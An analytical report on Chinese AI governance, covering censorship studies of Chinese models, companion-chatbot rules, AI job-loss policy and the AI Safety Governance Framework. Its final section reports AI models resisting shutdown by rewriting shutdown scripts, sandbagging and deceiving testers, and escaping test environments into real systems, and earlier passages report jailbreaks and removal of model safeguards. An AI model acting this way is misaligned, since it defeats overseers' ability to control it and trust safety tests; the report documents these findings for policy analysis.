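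Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, located the pattern of internal activity that marks a question as politically sensitive and removed it from four models. Refusals disappeared, but in the sample that people checked by hand, the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 out of 32 to 17. These counts only weakly support Frank's report that three of the models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, answered accurately after the removal.

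Political limits are also easy to add. Naseh and colleagues put 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and some of the censorship spread to other topics, but its scores in mathematics and science changed little. So a developer that wants to satisfy the regulator doesn't have to give up much capability.

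### From refusing to retelling

Counting refusals may soon miss most of the censorship. Frank gave several generations of Qwen 16 pointed questions in Chinese and had an AI judge score the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda):

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
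| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

With 16 questions, these percentages represent one refusal, then four, then none, which is not a clear trend. Frank also found that AI judges flag political evasion two to three times as often as human readers do.

However, much larger tests found the same shift. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. The researchers collected 21,708 answers about subjects such as Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests, and had two AI judges score refusal separately from official framing. Human experts checked a sample. Over four generations of Qwen, refusals fell while official framing rose. The generations also differ in size and design, so censorship policy may not explain the whole change.

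A fluent official answer can leave users unaware that something is missing, which a refusal would make obvious. The tests that companies must pass before launch limit how many ordinary questions about Chinese politics and history a model can refuse, which may have encouraged the change from refusals to official answers. A model that gives official answers can satisfy both the censors and this limit. Neither Frank nor Yang and colleagues tested this explanation, but it fits what they found.

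### Western models and unusual questions

Western models also withhold some political information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models with questions about political figures in six languages. It found refusals or selective omissions in all of them, mostly tailored to each provider's home audience.

American models can also refuse to criticise Xi. Osmonbekov describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but produced all five about Donald Trump. Ten models, including DeepSeek, refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer ones. Waight and colleagues found that several American models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably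 in Chinese than in English. Their tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases more often.

The difference is clearest on plain factual questions. Claude may refuse to make a flyer against Xi, but the leading Western models will describe what happened at Tiananmen. Frank paired 32 questions about China with close Western equivalents, such as the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. Of 38 models with usable results, four censored the questions about China over 20 percentage points more often than the Western ones. Three of the four models were Chinese, including Baidu's Ernie, and the other was Amazon's Nova. All the leading Western models treated the two sets about equally, as did several Chinese models. Kimi K2's gap fell from 88 points in an earlier round with only eight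 pairs to 9 points with 32, so small tests of this kind deserve little trust.

Some researchers choose questions that few people would ask. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept the 100 that Qwen3 answered least accurately. That suited their purpose, but their results don't show how often an ordinary user meets censorship. Naseh and colleagues took about 90% of their censored questions from Reddit and Twitter. Real people had written these, but people who argue about China on Reddit aren't typical users either. Chatbots can also refuse everyday questions. DeepSeek wouldn't give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

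### Chinese models abroad

When a German company runs a downloaded Qwen model for German customers, Alibaba's filters and the 2023 Measures don't apply, but the model keeps whatever Alibaba trained into it. Many companies and developers are in this position. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

Foreign developers can remove political limits by retraining the models. The American company Perplexity did this with R1, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and its version showed none of R1's stock answers or refusals on the 10,030 test questions. The limits can also disappear when a developer distils a Chinese model into a smaller one. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the American firm CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the censorship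 didn't carry over. CTGT tested only one pair of models. It also sells customised models to companies, though it says it doesn't base those on Chinese ones.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, however, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official "guidance" of opinion. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's own distilled versions of R1, but they asked in English and counted only refusals and stock answers. Frank tested one of the same small models in Chinese, and human reviewers found propaganda in 78% of its answers. Retraining seems to remove refusals fairly easily, but a slant in how a model describes events is harder to detect and probably harder to remove.

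The slant extends beyond Chinese affairs. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence service that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" on questions of Estonian security. UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes another audit, in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian but sometimes repeated Kremlin talking points in Russian. Russian-language training data could explain those answers without any instruction from Beijing. None of these tests shows that Chinese officials wanted political limits to spread abroad. Developers may find it cheaper to train one model for every market.

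### What refusals reveal about the state's priorities

The best evidence about priorities comes from an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each one in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, or in two invented towns, and left the rest of the text almost unchanged. The requests varied in whether they sought help organising people or only expressing an opinion, and in whether they supported or opposed the government.

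Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. Whether a request involved organising people affected refusals more than whether it criticised the government, and the models often refused to help even with peaceful pro-government rallies. This pattern closely resembles the legal test in the 2023 Measures, which singles out services with a "capacity for social mobilisation". It also matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that might lead people to organise.

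The same study is less conclusive about Chinese models as a group. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. The comparison covered only eight models, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

The tests also do not show that Chinese developers protect the Party better than they protect the public. NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek appears to have neglected ordinary safety, but its political limits were no stronger. Naseh and colleagues bypassed R1's political limits in about 98% of cases.

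Researchers also can't tell from a refusal who ordered it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models refused some simple criticism of the government, even though they distinguished criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests. The researchers suggest that companies block too much because they risk punishment for letting forbidden content through. In that case, some refusals reflect a company's fear of punishment more than the state's wishes. Services under the same rules also differ widely, which suggests that companies have a lot of discretion.

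ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals in Pan and Xu's study, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. That timing may explain its openness, but its origin in a university project may explain it just as well. Pan and Xu say they haven't shown that regulation caused the censorship.

The clearest link to the government comes from an official account of a 2025 campaign in Beijing, which Pan and Xu quote. In it, officials credit companies such as 360 with blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately. This shows that officials wanted better political filters and were pleased to get them, at least from the companies they named.

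## Companion chatbots and job losses as threats to social order

The government also worries about AI's effects on social order, apart from what chatbots say about the Party. In its technical guidance of September 2025, TC260 warned that AI was "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education" and so challenging the traditional social order, as Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. Officials have since written binding rules for chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers, and have tried to slow job losses to AI while pushing companies to adopt it.

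### Rules for chatbots that imitate people

A companion app gives users an invented friend, relative or partner to talk to. The CAC published draft rules for such apps on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. On 10 April 2026 it issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, together with the NDRC, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The rules took effect on 15 July.

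In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, Jia and Long (2026) mention media reports that some extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent. The Economist's *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026) points to an apparent rise in "AI boyfriends". Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that regulators had concentrated on algorithms and content but were now responding to what human-like AI does to people's psychology, behaviour and social relations. Within a few weeks, ministries also issued rules on ethics reviews and standards for humanoid robots, and the CAC proposed rules for digital humans.

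The changes are easiest to see by reading the two versions side by side. The draft is the CAC's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation of the final text.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any that imitate a person and interact emotionally with users | Only those with continuous emotional interaction, which leaves out most tools for customer service, work, study and research |
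| Users who threaten suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship at any age under 18 | No virtual relatives or partners at all; parents' consent for other companion services under 14 |
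| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings, but no such ban |
| Long sessions | After two hours, a reminder to take a break | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent only for chats that count as sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

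The final text forbids companies to pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Companies may not aim for their services to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them addicted. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind any who seem too dependent with a pop-up or similar notice. When a user wants to leave, the app must stop at once and may not prolong the conversation.

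These duties vary a lot in strength. An inspector can easily check whether an app lets people leave, but would find it much harder to judge when a warm and attentive companion starts to pander "excessively", because the rules set no threshold. The two-hour reminder is easy to enforce but probably does little, since users can dismiss it.

The biggest retreat concerns users in crisis. The draft required a person to take over as soon as a user clearly spoke of suicide or self-harm, which would have forced a popular app to keep trained staff on duty day and night. The final version lets the company choose how to intervene, but it requires every user to register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The draft asked only minors and older people for contacts. The company will therefore know whom to call, but users who confide in a chatbot to avoid telling their families have less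 privacy than they may think.

The draft required 15-year-olds to get a parent's permission to use a companion chatbot, including a virtual girlfriend. The final version bans virtual girlfriends for them even with permission, but no longer requires permission for other kinds of companion.

Every service must carry out a safety assessment before launch and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. It must repeat this when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, when new technology changes it substantially, or when it might endanger national security or the public interest. The user thresholds are the same in both versions of the rules. They are far more predictable than the trigger in the 2023 rules for chatbots, under which officials must judge whether a service has a "capacity for social mobilisation".

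### Whom the duties protect

Political content still comes first in the list of content that companion chatbots may not produce, and that part of the list grew between the draft and the final version. The draft named threats to national security, damage to the nation's honour, harm to ethnic unity, illegal religious activity and rumours that disturb economic and social order. The final text adds incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, separatism, violations of core socialist values, "historical nihilism" (the official term for accounts of history that undercut the Party's own) and stirring up conflict between groups. Regulators had likewise lengthened the political list in the 2023 rules while relaxing duties that companies found hard to meet.

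The longer list probably changes little in practice. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) points out that the new rules supplement the older ones, so companion apps already had to follow the 2023 content duties.

Most of the remaining duties protect users. The rules on leaving the app, chat data, age and crises would make sense even in a country without censorship. The safety assessment has the same emphasis. It covers how the company handles users in extreme distress, how long people use the service, how old they are, protections for minors and older people, and how the company deals with complaints. Political speech isn't listed by name, but assessors also look at the training data, which must conform to core socialist values.

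The government also removed a provision that would have helped it keep order. The draft required companies to restrict or cut off users who presented a "major safety hazard", keep records and report to the authorities. It was unclear whether this meant users who were at risk themselves or those who posed a risk to others. The final version covers only hazards in the service itself and drops the reporting requirement. Companies must still report illegal use under the 2023 rules, but if surveillance had been the main purpose of the companion rules, the CAC would probably have kept the provision.

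The ban on encouraging dependence is harder to classify. It protects lonely people from apps that profit from them, but it also expresses an official view that people ought to live with other humans. Beijing may also fear for the birth rate if young people prefer virtual partners. This is a guess based on what TC260's experts had written about changing views on childbirth, since neither version of the rules mentions marriage or births. A simpler reason is that a suicide linked to a chatbot is a public scandal as well as a tragedy, and officials have instructions to stop such scandals from becoming political.

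The fines are new, whereas in 2023 the government removed the fine from its draft. The highest fine, 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), applies when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A large technology company could easily pay that, but an order to stop the service would damage it far more.

### How job losses became a political worry

Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes two surveys of about a dozen Chinese specialists who advise the government and companies on AI policy. In early 2024 they ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven risks. In early 2026 they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific", and a dozen people can't represent a government, but official documents also give jobs more weight than they used to.

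Sheehan guesses that officials were calm about job losses earlier because they expected AI to affect workers as past economic upheaval had. Senior officials are about 60 on average and grew up with constant upheaval that made nearly everyone richer. China's GDP per person rose 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and as long as the economy kept growing, people who lost one job usually found a better one.

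Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that events in Wuhan had changed official thinking. In 2024, Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service there, called Radish Run (Apollo Go in English). In late June, a Wuhan taxi company published a letter that accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but the passages on robotaxis spread online. A couple of weeks later, a Baidu car hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and robotaxis became a top trending topic.

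Accounts differ on what the drivers did. The Economist and Scanlon's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) both report that drivers petitioned the authorities to restrict the service. Sheehan mentions the company's letter, not a petition by drivers. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the system by ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but found no trace of this "strike" online. It may be a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence.

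According to Scanlon, the authorities responded by freezing Baidu's approvals for new vehicles and for expansion into other cities for several months in the second half of 2024. This is the clearest case so far of the Chinese government holding back an AI product because of its effect on jobs. Scanlon also reports, based only on one industry representative's account, that the delivery company Meituan limited its driverless vehicles under government pressure to protect its couriers.

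Even an angry letter and a minor accident could prompt such a change of mind because taxi drivers are numerous, angry about the same thing and able to stop work together. Chinese censors have long tried hardest to prevent this kind of organised action. Mass job losses would also break what Scanlon calls a tacit bargain, in which people accept Party rule in exchange for rising living standards, and would give them a reason to act together.

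The labour market was already weak. Urban unemployment averaged a modest 5.2% in 2025, according to *New policies seek to boost employment* (Li, 2026), but youth unemployment reached 18.9% that August as new graduates began looking for work. It was still 16.9% in March 2026. No one has shown how much of this is due to AI. Scanlon lists weak hiring by private companies and the property crisis among the other causes.

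The Economist cites a report by a state think-tank in which the share of workers who worried that AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The magazine doesn't name the think-tank or say how many workers it surveyed, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. It also notes that people in China are consistently more optimistic about AI than people elsewhere. Both can be true, since someone can expect AI to make the country richer and still fear for their own job.

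AI also threatens some workers' jobs more than others. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* roughly estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require physical presence and manual skill, compared with 47% in the United States. Current AI tools threaten most of these workers less directly than young people starting office careers. In a 2025 *People's Daily* survey, about 72% of young respondents said they worried about good jobs and the impact of AI, a concern second only to the cost of housing and living.

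Anxiety about jobs can look like enthusiasm for AI. In March 2026, hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, installed on their devices. Many were students facing a poor job market. The tech analyst Poe Zhao told The Economist that the turnout was "closer to grassroots career anxiety" than to a love of technology.

### Rulings on workers replaced by AI

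Rulings in two labour disputes have become the best-known official response to that anxiety. In the first, a Beijing company dismissed an employee surnamed Liu after automating the data work Liu had done by hand. Chinese labour law lets an employer end a contract when a material change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. The company argued that AI was such a change. The ruling rejected this and awarded Liu compensation, because the company had chosen to adopt AI and could have foreseen the consequences. Under the ruling, the company should first have tried to renegotiate the contract, retrain Liu or find Liu another position.

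Scanlon calls this a court ruling, while Sheehan describes it as a labour arbitration, the stage before court. Sheehan's version fits better with the fact that Beijing's labour bureau, not a court, publicised the case in December 2025. A commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, translated by Sheehan, approved of the outcome and accused such employers of "offloading the normal risks of technological iteration onto the worker".

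The second case did go through the courts. A man surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, checking the answers of AI models. The company later told him that AI had affected his position and offered him another one at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026). Zhou refused, and the company dismissed him. He won at arbitration and in a lower court, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision.

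The court found only that the company hadn't shown that it was shrinking or in difficulty, or that it had become "impossible to continue the employment contract", as quoted in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). A company that is losing money could still cut staff, and AI may be one reason it needs fewer people afterwards.

The court published the case on 28 April 2026, just before International Workers' Day. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the case was part of a collection about protecting the rights of "AI enterprises and workers", so the court presented itself as supporting the AI industry even while defending labor rights.

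Caixin calls the Beijing "model case" a key precedent, and Scanlon likens it to binding precedent in American law. This overstates the weight of a case whose authority comes from a city labour bureau. Still, arbitrators and employers can learn from such cases what officials prefer, which can matter a great deal in China. Sheehan at first doubted that many workers could use labour law against their bosses, because he had never heard of anyone doing so at the Chinese companies where he had worked. A friend then told him that workers commonly bring such cases and often win.

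The rulings protect people who already have jobs, but not graduates whom companies never hire because software does the work of junior employees. They may even make companies more reluctant to hire. Young people starting office careers are the most exposed to AI, so the rulings fail to protect the group that officials have most reason to worry about. Sheehan thinks the authorities see the rulings as a way to slow the change and gain time.

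### Spreading AI and protecting jobs at the same time

While tribunals were making it harder to replace workers, the State Council was calling for AI adoption across the economy. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Scanlon's summary. Under the plan, officials are also to assess the risks to employment, steer innovation towards work that creates jobs, and reduce the impact on workers. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document* describes this as a dual track of technological progress and stronger social safeguards.

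At first the second track contained little. A few months later, a standards group published guidance on assessing generative AI's effect on employment. The guidance was general and voluntary, but Sheehan warns against dismissing it for that reason. The duty to label AI-generated content began as a barely enforced line in a 2021 regulation and had become a detailed requirement by autumn 2025.

Higher authorities then took up the subject. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee called for better assessment of how new technology affects jobs, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*. On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and employment, as Xinhua reported in *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). The new Five-Year Plan in March briefly addressed the problem. In June the State Council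 issued a plan for an "employment-first" strategy up to 2030. The plan also prioritised stable employment in labour-intensive industries, according to Huang's *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*.

The promised document, a guideline from the State Council's General Office, appeared on 23 October 2026 with 18 tasks in six areas. The first task in the full text, published by 第一财经, tells officials to carry out the AI Plus plan in depth. Only the sixth deals directly with slowing the replacement of workers. It says AI should go first to dangerous jobs and those that employers struggle to fill. Officials should be careful about how widely, intensively and quickly they spread it in labour-intensive industries.

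Under the same task, the guideline encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them move to other jobs. The period is voluntary, and the guideline doesn't set its length.

The seventh task has more force. When officials review AI projects in the field of market access that could cause large job losses, they must assess the employment risk, and the departments concerned must arrange help for workers. Ma Yide, a deputy in the national legislature, had proposed a similar system earlier in the year. The guideline does not require officials to refuse a project that would eliminate too many jobs. For AI projects in other fields, they are to make such assessments "in light of actual conditions", which gives them wide discretion to skip one.

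Much of the rest is about creating jobs. Eastern provinces are to build the core AI industry, while central and western provinces take on work such as labelling data and assembling smart devices. The government also wants more AI engineers and AI trainers. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) cites a recruitment platform on which AI-related job postings rose by 789% in a year, but does not give the original number. Zhou's case is a reason for caution about these new jobs. He had one of them, checking the output of language models, and his employer said that AI had made it less necessary within a few years.

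For people who do lose their jobs, the guideline offers career advice, training, help finding work or starting a business, and full, on-time unemployment benefits for those who have paid into the scheme. It also calls for wider pension coverage for people without regular employment. Some Chinese experts want far more. Scanlon reports that Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, argued in February 2026 that AI would eventually replace all human jobs, and that Beijing should raise social spending and look into a universal basic income. The guideline's 18 tasks do not include a basic income.

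Xi's views make such a scheme unlikely. In a 2021 speech he criticised Latin American countries for welfare systems that he said had produced "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes", and a 2022 article in his name warned against "welfarism". He objects partly because governments can promise more than they can afford, so he might accept more spending if AI made the country much richer. For now, workers have to do most of the adapting themselves.

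Officials are also trying to manage how people feel about AI's effect on jobs. On the day of the labour ministry's January announcement, *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？* (Qiu, 2026) reminded readers that earlier technical revolutions had created new jobs and told them that anxiety was useless and hard work was what counted. A headline in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, quoted by Sheehan, read "technological anxiety must also be controllable". According to Xinhua's Chinese summary, the labour and planning departments' duties under the October guideline include "publicity and guidance" to create a good social atmosphere for employment.

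Officials therefore seem to see two problems, the loss of jobs and the fear of losing them. The Economist quotes Sheehan as saying that it is hard to know which worries the leadership more. The fear could become dangerous even if AI destroys few jobs, because frightened people spend less and may protest. But mixed messages make reassurance less effective. In a *Beijing Daily* interview of 3 November 2026, the economist Zhang Jie said that there was no need to magnify the anxiety, but also that AI mainly replaces people, whereas the internet had mainly connected them, and that the guideline was meant to prevent a huge short-term shock.

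Whether Beijing can have both widespread AI adoption and social order depends mostly on how fast AI spreads. If it spreads gradually, workers can retire, retrain or move, and the government never has to choose. Scanlon argues that the fear of unrest may make China less capable of disruptive adoption than many Americans assume. The freeze in Wuhan supports this, but it lasted only months. More than a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis were operating there by March 2026, when that many broke down at once and stranded passengers on highways. Xinhua reported that over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

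The timing of the October guideline on jobs also suggests that technological goals come before employment. Two days earlier, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council had jointly called for full implementation of AI Plus in every industry, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. The guideline on jobs came from the State Council's General Office alone. A government adviser in Beijing told The Economist that the Party, if it had to choose, would put its technological goals above everything else, because it regards winning the AI race as a matter of "life or death".

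## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 issued its warning about the traditional social order in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that it has published every September since 2024. In it, state experts also describe AI that escapes human control, a risk that the 2023 chatbot rules do not address. No law requires anyone to follow the Framework. Its three versions are useful mainly for tracking which risks the regulator's experts have come to fear, and how few of them the binding rules for companies cover so far.

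### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 led the writing of version 1.0, published on 9 September 2024, and collected views from across the AI field, according to Geopolitechs. China's computer emergency response centre (CNCERT), which also works under the CAC, organised the drafting of version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, alongside state institutes and universities. The companies therefore helped describe the dangers of their own products, which probably made the text better informed and may have made it milder.

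TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) puts loss of control last in its list of risks, under ethics. It gives the subject one sentence, about AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans". The official English version presents this simply as a risk. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), summarises it more tentatively, saying such a future "could not be ruled out". *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, credits version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That description is generous to the framework's coverage of loss of control, but fairer to its coverage of weapons.

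TC260 warned that AI could help people without expertise design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It told developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data and to get better at tracing what people use their systems for. A year later, the updated framework acknowledged that broad training data may contain the basics anyway and that a model with a search tool can look up more, but it still recommended filtering the data.

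The central government has said less about this danger. In November 2025, the State Council's white paper on arms control called the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses "increasingly prominent". Its passages on nuclear and biological weapons didn't mention AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The newsletter suggests the government may have mentioned chemicals simply to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.

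The preface to Version 2.0 says that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" over the previous year. The new version adds a principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", and says that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and then compete with humans for power. Its appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, and for "extreme situations" the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". Jiang reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the core aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang was explaining an official text on the regulator's own site, so his enthusiasm is to be expected, but the CAC evidently didn't mind readers taking the new principle seriously.

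The table gives a characteristic phrase or two on each subject, not the full contents of each version. The wording for 3.0 is translated from the Chinese.

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "attempting to seize control from humans" | "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" | Models may "hide their real abilities" and "refuse users' instructions" |
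| Weapons | "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons | Attackers can build "autonomous cyberattack weapons" |
| Open-weight models | Flaws lead to "risk transmission to downstream models" | "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" | Safeguards may be "removed, weakened or bypassed" |
| Political and "cognitive" risks | Threats to "ideological security"; "cognitive warfare" | "information content risks" | Attackers can make models "output illegal information" |
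| Social order | "challenges to stable performance of traditional social order" | "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor" | Effects on "social structure", "cultural paradigms" and "ethical norms" |

TC260 used "cognitive warfare" to mean using fake news, images and videos to interfere in another country's affairs, and using social media bots to determine what people talk about. It proposed countering this with better technology for detecting AI-generated content. Version 3.0 refers to "illegal information", which under the 2023 rules includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, though the phrase sounds less political. The Framework has therefore kept political control as a concern while giving more attention to other risks.

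### Version 3.0

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The official announcement, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the bodies that drafted this version under CAC guidance.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with AI's move from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Further on, the framework says that AI has "already shown" a tendency toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors and progress speeds itself up. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 described AI escaping human control as a future possibility. Version 3.0 treats at least the beginning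 of the process as a fact, although it doesn't predict how it will end.

The AI Safety Governance Framework still lists escape from human control among the "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of AI on society. But it now also lists misbehaving models in the first group of risks, among ordinary technical defects such as invented facts and poor data. According to the framework, a model may break rules to complete a task, take permissions and resources that nobody gave it, get around security measures, and even deceive the people testing it. Engineers can look for these defects today, but not for self-awareness.

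A box gives examples from "industry reports". Some models refused to shut down when users told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better result. Others broke out of isolated test environments and into real systems to improve their scores.

That last example closely resembles an incident Xinhua had described in August. During a cybersecurity test, several OpenAI models used an unknown flaw in other companies' software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Xinhua added that Anthropic had reviewed about 141,000 records of its tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission.

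The box doesn't name any company. Naming companies could easily have embarrassed the Americans, but Chinese models weren't above suspicion either. The Straits Times notes that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment of the British AI Security Institute.

The AI Safety Governance Framework concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. This is awkward for the CAC because its filing system relies on companies testing their models before launch, and a model that behaves differently during testing could pass and then misbehave in use.

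A second box covers cyberattacks that AI carries out on its own. In research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. The main text describes how, even without a malicious user, an agent with a legitimate task can overstep its limits, form the intention to attack and carry out the attack. In a serious case, this could cause widespread damage without warning.

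In an entry on defence in the same section, the AI Safety Governance Framework says that AI's uneven development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace, but it doesn't specify who is ahead. The best Chinese models are months behind the American ones, so the entry probably reflects, at least partly, concern about China's own exposure.

The principle of preventing loss of control is also more concrete than a year earlier. TC260 now names agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The aim is to keep AI "always under human control". Xi Jinping had used nearly the same phrase in a July speech. As a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* observed, the speech also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. These match two of the Framework's categories. The experts' vocabulary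 may have reached the top leadership, or the speech and the Framework may have drawn on the same internal documents.

Agents get an annex of nine pages, longer than the other two annexes put together. In the main text, their risks fall into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands the user, wanders off course or starts to pursue an attacker's goal.
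- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with a tool or service that the agent calls, or with the answers it gets back.
- **Memory.** Stored information leaks, becomes distorted or comes from someone who wants to mislead the agent.

Most of this is ordinary computer security applied to a new kind of software. A company could follow it without having a view on whether AI will compete with humans for power.

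The drafters criticise both open-weight and closed models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't repair every copy already downloaded. One company alone designs a closed model's safeguards, which outsiders can hardly check and users can't adapt. Most leading American models are closed, so the comparison partly defends the Chinese approach. However, the drafters went further than in 2025, when their only remedy was a better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found "unsatisfying". The interviewer in a state television programme, transcribed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that version 3.0 sets "red lines" for downloading and using open models.

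American export controls also appear in the list, under supply chains. TC260 writes that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to hold others back and "maliciously" cut the global AI supply chain. Version 1.0 included a similar complaint about chips, software and tools, to which TC260 has since added services. The framework thus treats a country that stops selling chips to China as a source of AI risk, so Western negotiators who hope to discuss only the loss of control over AI should expect their Chinese counterparts to raise chips as well.

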